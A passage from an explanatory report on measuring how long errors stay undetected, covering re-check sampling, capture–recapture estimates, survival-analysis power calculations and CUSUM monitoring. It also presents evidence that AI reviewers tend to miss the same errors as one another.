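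Outside information about *p* can distinguish slower detection from fewer errors. Stoner and colleagues had estimates from separate studies that the Brazilian system detected 91%, 84% and 87% of tuberculosis cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. They used these estimates to set a prior for the reporting rate.

Repeat reports can help separate slower detection from fewer errors. The first report shows that a problem exists, and later reports show how often people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses this method for problems that residents report to a city. Suppose 50 bugs each stay open for two months after the first report and receive 25 duplicate reports in total. That is 0.25 reports per bug per month, so a bug would wait about four months on average for its first report. This assumes that the reporting rate is constant and that hidden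 bugs are reported as often as known ones. Bugs that few users encounter are less likely to have been reported, so the true average wait is probably longer.

### Re-checking a random sample

The most direct method is to re-check a random sample of old work items much more thoroughly than usual. Suppose 300 of this year's 10,000 items have a known error after 12 months. The team re-checks 400 of the other 9,700 and finds errors in 12 of them, or 3%. If the re-check catches 80% of the errors present, the true share is 3% / 0.8 = 3.75%, which implies about 364 unfound errors among the 9,700.

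The team has therefore made about 664 errors and found 45% of them. If latency is exponential, the mean *m* satisfies

1 − exp(−12/*m*) = 0.45,

so *m* is about 20 months.

The result is uncertain because it rests on only twelve finds. The 95% interval for the share of re-checked items in which the team would find an error runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. The table shows the same calculation applied to this interval.

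| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checked items with an error found | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Unfound errors in all 9,700 items | 209 | 364 | 627 |
| Share of errors found by 12 months | 59% | 45% | 32% |
| Mean latency if exponential (months) | 13 | 20 | 31 |

Re-checking 1,600 items and finding 48 errors would narrow the range for the mean to between 16 and 25 months.

Unlike the 45%, the mean depends on the shape of the latency distribution. If 40% of errors will never be found, the same 45% implies a mean of only 8.6 months for the rest. Repeating the re-check on items aged 3, 6 and 24 months would trace the survival function up to the oldest age sampled without assuming a curve.

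#### Comparing two years

Suppose a similar re-check of last year's work put its total at 1,000 errors, of which the team had found 600 by 12 months. Taking those figures as exact, the two explanations for this year's 300 finds predict different results from the new re-check:

| Explanation | Errors made | Still unfound | Expected finds in 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many errors, same detection | 500 | 200 | 7 |
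| Same number of errors, slower detection | 1,000 | 700 | 23 |

The re-check found 12 errors. If the only change were that the team made fewer errors, chance would produce a count of 12 or more about 4% of the time. If the only change were slower detection, it would produce a count of 12 or fewer about 1% of the time. The best estimate is that the team made about a third fewer errors and that the share it found within a year fell from 60% to 45%.

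#### How good is the re-check?

The 80% catch rate also needs evidence. One way to measure it is to plant errors in some of the items and count how many the re-checkers catch. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the use of planted errors in software testing to Mills. They also cite Musa and others, who argue that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones.

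Ordinary review missed the errors left after a year, so they are probably harder to catch than a typical error. If the re-check caught only 40% of them, there would be about 728 unfound errors, and the mean latency would be 35 months instead of 20.

The comparison between years is more robust. A catch rate of 40% in both years would double the estimated number of unfound errors in each, but the share found would still have fallen clearly, from 43% to 29%. The comparison is only valid if the team uses the same re-check in both years, because a better tool in the second year would make detection seem to have slowed.

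Items with a known error may contain others, so the team should re-check a sample of those too. It should also record errors found in the re-check separately from those found in ordinary work. In an estimate of how long errors last without the re-check, the re-check errors count as right-censored at 12 months. Recording them as ordinary discoveries would distort the latency figures, as a new detector does when it clears a backlog.

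### Running the same detector on old versions

For errors that a program can recognize, a team can check all of its work instead of a sample. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) did this for Linux, using twelve automatic checkers on 21 snapshots of the kernel covering seven years. Each checker looks for violations of one rule, such as the rule that code must release any lock it takes.

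A checker flags a bug whether or not a developer has noticed it. The first and last snapshots containing the bug show roughly when developers introduced and removed it. The data also include bugs still present in the newest snapshot, with their age so far, though their removal dates are still unknown. This turns right truncation into right-censoring, which the Kaplan–Meier method can handle.

Chou and colleagues estimated bug lifetimes using three checkers with few false alarms. Of the bugs these found, 423 had disappeared by the newest snapshot and 363 were still there. The estimated mean lifetime was 1.85 years, with a standard error of 0.13, and the median was 1.25 years. Leaving out the surviving bugs would have discarded almost half the data.

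The average age of the bugs in the newest snapshot was only about one year. Growth in the kernel explains this better than Chou and colleagues' comparison with living people, whose average age is well below life expectancy. With a constant hazard and a steady volume of code, the average age of surviving bugs would equal their mean lifetime, not fall below it. But the kernel almost doubled in size in the last two years of the study, and at that growth rate the constant-hazard formula gives an average age of 1.1 years for bugs with a mean lifetime of 1.85 years.

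This design also separates error rates from detection, at least for the kinds of error the checkers recognize. Fewer new bugs appear between snapshots if developers make fewer errors, while existing bugs disappear more slowly if developers take longer to find them. A team could label each new bug as AI-written or human-written and compare both rates. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* checked only the latest version of each project, so adding earlier snapshots to its data would show when the issues no longer present in that version disappeared.

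The study has several limitations:

- **It measures removal.** This is only a rough guide to when somebody noticed the bug.
- **The snapshots are about four months apart on average.** The checkers miss bugs that came and went between two snapshots, which makes the average lifetime too long. Treating the first and last snapshots with a bug as its exact dates makes it too short.
- **The researchers affected the result.** They had reported several hundred bugs to the developers, and 95 bugs in the study made their last appearance in the version they had checked. Treating these as right-censored raises the mean to 2.5 years and the median to 1.7.
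- **The bugs are simple.** The checkers look for local mistakes in the code, so the results may not apply to a misunderstood requirement or a flawed design.

### Estimating hidden errors from two reviewers

Capture–recapture estimates how many errors two reviewers have both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some of them, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers began using it for inspections in 1992.

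Suppose two reviewers examine the same work separately. Reviewer A finds 60 errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. B found half of A's errors. If B is equally likely to find the errors that A missed, B found half of all errors, so there are 100. In general, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain.

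The method assumes that finding an error is independent between reviewers. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to relax this assumption. For two reviewers, their formula is

errors missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both.

The odds ratio compares B's odds of finding an error that A found with B's odds of finding one that A missed. It equals 1 if the reviewers are independent. In the example, A alone found 30 errors and B alone found 20, so an odds ratio of 1 implies that both reviewers missed 20 errors, and an odds ratio of 5 implies that both missed 100. The odds ratio can't be estimated from the two lists, but an analyst who believes it is between 1 and 5 can report a range of 20 to 100 missed errors.

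When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the odds ratio is above 1 and the standard formula underestimates the total. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this often happens in public health and demography.

This can happen even if reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose there are 100 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds 90 errors on average, and both find 65 of them. The formula gives a total of about 125 instead of 200. Together the reviewers find 115, so the estimated total would leave about 10 errors unfound, when there are really 85.

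Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. With four or more, they recommend a version that accounts for some errors being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on past experience.

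False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimated total. Two reviewers rarely make the same false report, so false alarms lengthen the lists but add little to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works through a simple case where one list is complete and correct. If only half the entries on the other list are real, the estimated total is twice the true one. A team should therefore confirm each reported error before using the formula.

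### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI authors?

If AI systems both write and review the work, they may share blind spots. Capture–recapture would then underestimate the number of hidden errors, and a re-check by another AI system would catch fewer of them than expected.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for a direct test of the formula, because the number of errors is known. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and 150 errors were planted in them. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. The formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35 = 102 errors, which implies that 17 escaped both reviewers, but the actual number was 65.

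The odds ratio here is 3.7. If it also applied to reviewers A and B above, they would have missed about 75 errors instead of 20.

Two reviews by Claude would have been even more misleading. Together they found 64 errors, and the formula would have put the total below 80. When two sessions used the same model, 52% to 62% of the errors found by either were found by both. The overlap between Claude and the other companies' models was 37% to 46%. Song cautions that differences in how many errors each model finds could explain part of this gap. An automatic procedure matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

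The experiment shows that AI reviewers miss many of the same errors, but because those errors were planted, it doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming problems, then each reviewed both sets of programs without running the code.

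| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs | Corrected | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 |

A different reviewer corrected no more faults in Claude's programs than Claude did. Claude corrected five more faults in GPT-5.5's programs than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the better programmer. The results are therefore weak evidence that models are especially likely to miss their own mistakes. A reviewer may also correct a fault without noticing it, since a rewritten program may work by chance.

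Patel and colleagues also tested whether reviewing its own work helps a model avoid the defects in their collection, which are slow to surface. Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the later defect in 25% of cases without a review and 36% with one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 18% and 24%. In one case, all eleven models tested made the same mistake, which a one-line change would have fixed.

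#### How much does a different model help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

One study compared 15 models from five families, using a method that reads each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, and it did not fall with another way of reading the verdicts.

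The formula shows why using a different family helps so little. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of errors. With a correlation of 0.36 both miss 9.8%, and with 0.26 both miss 8.2%. Out of 1,000 errors, 98 would remain at the higher correlation and 82 at the lower, but capture–recapture would estimate 15 and 21.

Gorbett and colleagues also show that agreement alone is not enough to determine how many errors two models share, though it can sometimes prove that they share a few. If a team asks two reviewers whether a program accepts negative numbers and, separately, whether it rejects them, and both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error because one of those answers must be wrong. The method gives only a minimum, because two reviewers who both answer both questions wrongly look the same as two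 who are right.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Each model may miss fewer errors, but the models would be more likely to miss the same ones.

Using several models still finds more errors than using one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), AI models searching for security flaws found 265 confirmed causes in total, while the best model found 160 in two runs. Only 38 of the 265 were found by just one model. If the models found flaws independently, so much overlap would suggest that few flaws were left, but the same overlap would appear if the models tended to miss the same flaws.

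Human reviewers may find a wider variety of errors than AI reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models' and experts' assessments of cancer research papers. The models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts listed different, complementary ones. If AI systems have already reviewed AI-written work, a team could have people re-check at least part of the random sample. The team could then count the errors that people found but an AI re-check of the same items missed.

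## How soon would a real slowdown in detection show in the data?

A large slowdown can show within months, but a modest one may never show in an ordinary team's records. Suppose a team knows of 100 errors in last year's work and 100 in this year's, and the mean latency has doubled from 12 months to 24. The team needs about six and a half months of follow-up to have a good chance of noticing. If the mean has risen only to 15 months, 200 errors are too few to give the team that chance, however long it waits.

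These figures come from a formula that medical researchers use to plan trials. The formula depends on the number of errors found, because errors not yet found add little information about the hazard.

### How many discoveries a comparison needs

Suppose an analyst compares errors made before and after a possible slowdown, and the hazard ratio between the two groups is the same at every age. If people have found *d* errors in total, about half in each group, the estimated log of the hazard ratio has a standard error of about 2/√*d*. The usual test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance can also push the estimate towards zero. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power), the true value must therefore be another 0.84 standard errors away. Solving for *d*, as Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods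 for survival endpoints* does, gives Schoenfeld's formula:

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio.

With a constant hazard, doubling the mean latency gives a hazard ratio of 0.5, and the comparison needs about 66 discoveries. If mean latency lengthens by 25%, the ratio is 0.8 and the comparison needs about 631. A team that wants to detect only slowdowns can use a one-sided test. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reports that this test needs 52 discoveries for a ratio of 0.5 and 497 for a ratio of 0.8.

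The formula is an approximation that assumes, as ter Schure and colleagues explain, that the hazard ratio is fairly close to 1 and that each group's share of the cases still at risk stays about the same. Freedman's older formula, set out in *Simple Survival End Point Calculator* (2026), gives 71 and 636 discoveries instead of 66 and 631, so the choice of formula matters little here.

### From discoveries to months

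The wait depends on how quickly the discoveries arrive. With 100 errors in each group and mean latencies of 12 and 24 months, the expected number of finds after *t* months of follow-up is

100 × (1 − exp(−*t*/12)) + 100 × (1 − exp(−*t*/24)).

The total number of errors found reaches 66 after 6.6 months, with about 42 from the older group and 24 from the newer one. The table shows the wait for other slowdowns, each starting from a mean detection time of 12 months.

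| New mean latency (months) | Hazard ratio | Discoveries needed | Wait with 100 errors per group (months) | Wait with 1,000 errors per group (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 0.91 | 3,460 | never | never |
| 15 | 0.80 | 631 | never | 5.1 |
| 18 | 0.67 | 191 | at least 48 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 66 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

"Never" means the comparison needs more discoveries than there are errors. Even if the team found all 200 errors in the smaller groups, it would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the rise from 12 to 15 months.

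The waits are counted from the day the errors were made. If the newer group's errors come from three months of work, the average error was made about halfway through, so the team has to wait about a month and a half longer after the slowdown begins.

Growth changes the calculation because the newer group is larger. If *p* is one group's share of the cases, the general formula in *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) replaces the 4 with 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If work doubles every 6 months and the older group has 100 errors, a group from a year later has 400. Detecting a doubling of latency then takes about 103 discoveries instead of 66, but they accumulate sooner, after 4.7 months. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) warns that when groups are unequal, Schoenfeld's formula can underestimate or overestimate the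 number of cases needed.

#### Why these are best cases

All these waits assume that the team knows about every error, as it would if an auditor had planted them. Suppose an analyst instead has only a list of found errors, each of which had 6.6 months to be found. Even with the truncation-adjusted likelihood, the analyst would need about 2,550 found errors in each group, or 5,100 in total, to detect the slowdown that 66 discoveries can reveal when the unfound errors are known.

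### When only the hard errors take longer

The calculations so far assume that every error becomes harder to find by the same factor. A slowdown limited to the hardest errors takes longer to show in the data because few of those errors are found early even when detection is working well.

Suppose 80% of errors take a mean of 3 months to find, and the other 20%, the harder ones, take a mean of 24 months. If the mean for the harder errors doubles to 48 months, the mean for all errors rises from 7.2 months to 12.

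| Age of the errors | Found before the slowdown | Found after the slowdown | Errors needed in each group to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 73.6% | 71.5% | 7,300 |
| 12 months | 86.4% | 83.0% | 1,700 |
| 24 months | 92.6% | 87.8% | 600 |

By month 6, the share of errors found has changed by only 2 percentage points, although the mean latency has risen by two-thirds. A team with 1,000 known errors in each group would need about 16 months of follow-up to have an 80% chance of seeing the difference in the share found.

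The team can shorten this wait if it can identify the hard errors in advance. For example, an auditor who plants errors could label those that produce a wrong result without a crash and compare them separately. Each group of 1,000 would contain 200 such errors, and the doubling of their mean latency would show after about 6 months. The labels have to be based on the nature of the error, because the comparison is circular if the analyst labels errors as hard when they took a long time to find.

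### Slower reviewers and subtler errors

A slowdown that affects both old and new work shows much sooner than one that affects only new work. Suppose a team makes 100 errors a month, and each error has a constant hazard of being found, with a mean latency of 12 months. After years of steady work, the team has 1,200 unfound errors and finds 100 a month.

If reviewers become overloaded and the hazard of every unfound error halves, the team finds only about 50 errors in the next month, a drop that chance would almost never produce. The number then recovers as the stock of unfound errors grows, reaching 70 a month after one year and 82 after two. Someone who saw only the later figures might think the problem was going away, although errors were still taking twice as long to find.

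Suppose instead that reviewers work as before, but the team adopts an AI tool whose errors take twice as long to find. Reviewers keep finding older errors at the usual rate, so the number of errors found each month falls slowly, to 83 after six months, and never drops below 75. To see this slowdown early, the team has to group the errors it finds by when the work containing them was done.

The newest work provides little evidence about whether detection has slowed. Of 100 errors made a month ago, people would have found about 8 if the mean latency were 12 months and about 4 if it were 24, and chance alone typically shifts a count of 8 by about 3. Another month of new work helps a little, but most of the evidence comes from existing work getting older.

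### Checking every month

A team watching for a slowdown will probably check more than once, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculation for clinical trials, in which ten tests on accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the overall chance of a false alarm to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. In an example in Evan Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, testing after every observation raises the chance of a false alarm to 26.1%.

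Protecting against false alarms can require few extra discoveries if the team plans its checks in advance. For a hazard ratio of 0.7 and a one-sided test, ter Schure and colleagues report that a single test requires 195 discoveries. With ten checks, the O'Brien–Fleming method, which starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as data accumulate, needs at most 205. The Pocock method, which uses the same threshold throughout, needs at most 245 but can stop sooner when the difference is large.

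These methods need a maximum number of discoveries fixed in advance, so they don't suit a team that intends to keep watching indefinitely. Ter Schure and colleagues propose a test with no maximum. After each discovery, the analyst divides its probability under a slowdown of a chosen size by its probability under no slowdown, then multiplies all the ratios so far together. If there is no slowdown, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks.

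For example, suppose equal numbers of old and new errors are still unfound. With no slowdown, the next error found is equally likely to be old or new. If new errors have half the hazard of old ones, the next error found has a two-thirds chance of being old. Finding an old error therefore multiplies the product by 4/3, and finding a new one multiplies it by 2/3. If the slowdown is real and the groups stay about equal, the product takes roughly 53 discoveries on average to reach 20, though the number varies from case to case and can be much higher. A single one-sided test would need 52.

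### Cumulative-sum charts

Another approach is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the differences between expected and actual discoveries. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A run of months with slightly fewer discoveries than expected can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) notes that these charts detect small, lasting changes better than Shewhart charts, which judge each period separately.

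To watch for a halving of the hazard, a team would update its score each month as follows:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 0.5 × expected finds − 0.69 × actual finds).

The weights come from comparing the probability of the month's count under the two hazards, and 0.69 is the natural log of 2. If the team expects 20 finds a month and makes 20, the score falls by 3.9, but not below zero. If it makes only 10, the score rises by 3.1. With a threshold of 5, an alarm would typically come in the second month after the hazard halved, and false alarms would come at most about once in 12 years on average. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but would also delay real ones.

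The difficult part is calculating the expected number of finds, which should be the number of unfound errors times their usual hazard. If the team bases it on the amount of finished work instead, the chart will also raise an alarm when the work contains fewer errors. Delays in recording can cause false alarms too. *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence* describes the opposite effect in outbreak monitoring, where late reports can make health agencies miss an outbreak because the number of known cases stays below the alarm threshold.

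#### Simulated hospitals

*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly such charts react when failures become more frequent. The simulated hospitals each treated about 830 patients a year, and at the normal failure rate about half of the patients had a failure within a year. The table gives the average number of days until an alarm. Two of the three charts were designed for a particular increase in the hazard, and the third estimated the increase from the data.

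| True hazard, relative to normal | Chart designed for 1.4 times | Chart designed for 1.8 times | Chart that estimates the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (false alarm) | 5,510 | 5,478 | 5,528 |
| 1.2 | 409 | 639 | 480 |
| 1.4 | 205 | 240 | 229 |
| 2.0 | 110 | 101 | 95 |
| 3.0 | 75 | 65 | 52 |

A 20% change took more than a year to detect, even with hundreds of failures a year and every patient known. Choosing in advance to look for the wrong size of change could add months.

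These simulations test increases in the hazard, but a slowdown in detection is a decrease. Gomon and colleagues note that the charts can be reversed to monitor for decreases. Decreases are harder to detect, though, because they produce fewer events. At the same threshold, it takes about 2.5 times as many expected finds to trigger an alarm when the hazard halves as when it doubles.

#### Hip replacements

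The closest field records come from registers of hip replacements, where a failure may take years to appear. Gomon and colleagues applied their charts to six years of data from 97 Dutch hospitals. The register's own method was a yearly review of how many implants had failed within one year of surgery. Another method updated a chart each month but used the same one-year outcome, so each operation was included only after a year had passed.

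Among hospitals that the yearly review flagged in the first three years, charts that used each failure as it happened raised the alarm a median of 15 to 17 months earlier than the review. They were 7 to 9 months ahead of the monthly chart with the one-year outcome. But they missed two of the hospitals that the review flagged, and they flagged one or two others that it did not. Nobody knows which hospitals had a problem, so the data don't show whether the charts were more accurate than the review.

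In *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) replayed British data from 2004 to 2012, quarter by quarter. They tested 236 cup components, the part of the implant that fits into the pelvis, for a hazard of repeat surgery 1.5 times the normal level. They set the threshold so that a false alarm would occur about once in 40 years. The method identified three poorly performing brands before the national register named them as outliers.

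In both registers, hospitals or implants were compared with others in the same data. Begun and colleagues updated their comparison group every quarter because implants and surgical techniques kept changing. Such a comparison works well for finding one bad brand among many. A team that compared its AI-written work with everything else it produced could detect that errors in the AI-written work were taking longer to find, but it would miss a slowdown that affected all its work equally. To detect that, it would need a fixed baseline from before the change.

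### Which indicator reacts first?

A team could track the average latency of the errors it finds, the share of errors found within a fixed time, or the number of unfound errors that turn up in a re-check. In ordinary work, the total number of errors is unknown, so the team has to replace the share with the number of errors found per work item.

To compare these indicators, suppose a team finishes 1,000 work items a month containing 100 errors, and that these errors have a constant hazard of being found and a mean latency of 12 months. Then the hazard suddenly halves for all unfound errors. The last column instead shows what happens if detection stays the same but new work contains 56 errors per 1,000 items rather than 100.

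| Indicator | Before | 3 months after slowdown | 6 months after slowdown | 12 months after slowdown | 12 months after fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean latency of the latest month's finds (months) | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Errors found within 6 months, per 1,000 items | 39 | 31 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Errors still unfound at 6 months, per 1,000 items | 61 | 69 | 78 | 78 | 34 |

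The mean latency of finds is the worst of the three indicators. Six months after the slowdown, it has risen by only half a month, while chance typically shifts a monthly average by about a month and a half. When the team makes fewer errors, old ones make up more of the finds, which raises the mean more than a slowdown in detection does. If the amount of work is growing, the ceiling on observed means makes this indicator even less sensitive.

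Averages are unreliable for detecting change even when every duration is complete. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) simulated how long companies take to resolve technical incidents, using a long-tailed distribution with a median of 70 minutes. He compared two groups by their geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme values than ordinary means. With 100 incidents in each group, a test detected a 10% reduction in 9% of simulations, a 25% reduction in 38% and a 50% reduction in 97%. Detecting the 10% reduction reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group.

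*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, also concludes that average repair times are poorly suited to tracking trends. Davidovič simulated an improvement for three companies, but the average appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of their respective simulations, according to *What are MTTx metrics good for*, a blog post by the software vendor Blameless.

The count of errors found within 6 months reacts much more clearly. It begins to fall as soon as the slowdown starts, because some of the work reaching 6 months of age has spent part of that time under slower detection. The full effect appears after 6 months. A shorter window would show the full effect sooner, but it would include fewer errors and miss more of a slowdown limited to errors that are hard to find. The count can't distinguish the two scenarios, because it falls to 22 in both.

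The number of unfound errors moves in opposite directions in the two scenarios, so measuring it can distinguish them. But using it as the only warning would require a lot of re-checking. If a re-check catches 80% of the errors present, detecting the rise from 61 to 78 per 1,000 would require re-checking about 4,300 items before the slowdown and as many after it.

The indicators work better together. A team can watch the count every month, which takes almost no effort, and re-check a sample only when the count falls. It would then need to distinguish 78 unfound errors per 1,000 items, if detection had slowed, from 34, if the work had improved. That is easier than distinguishing 78 from 61. In a re-check of 250 items with no known error, the team would expect to find about 16 errors in the first case and about 7 in the second. A sample of that size would reveal the slowdown about four times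 in five, provided the team knew its earlier error rate and the re-check's catch rate.
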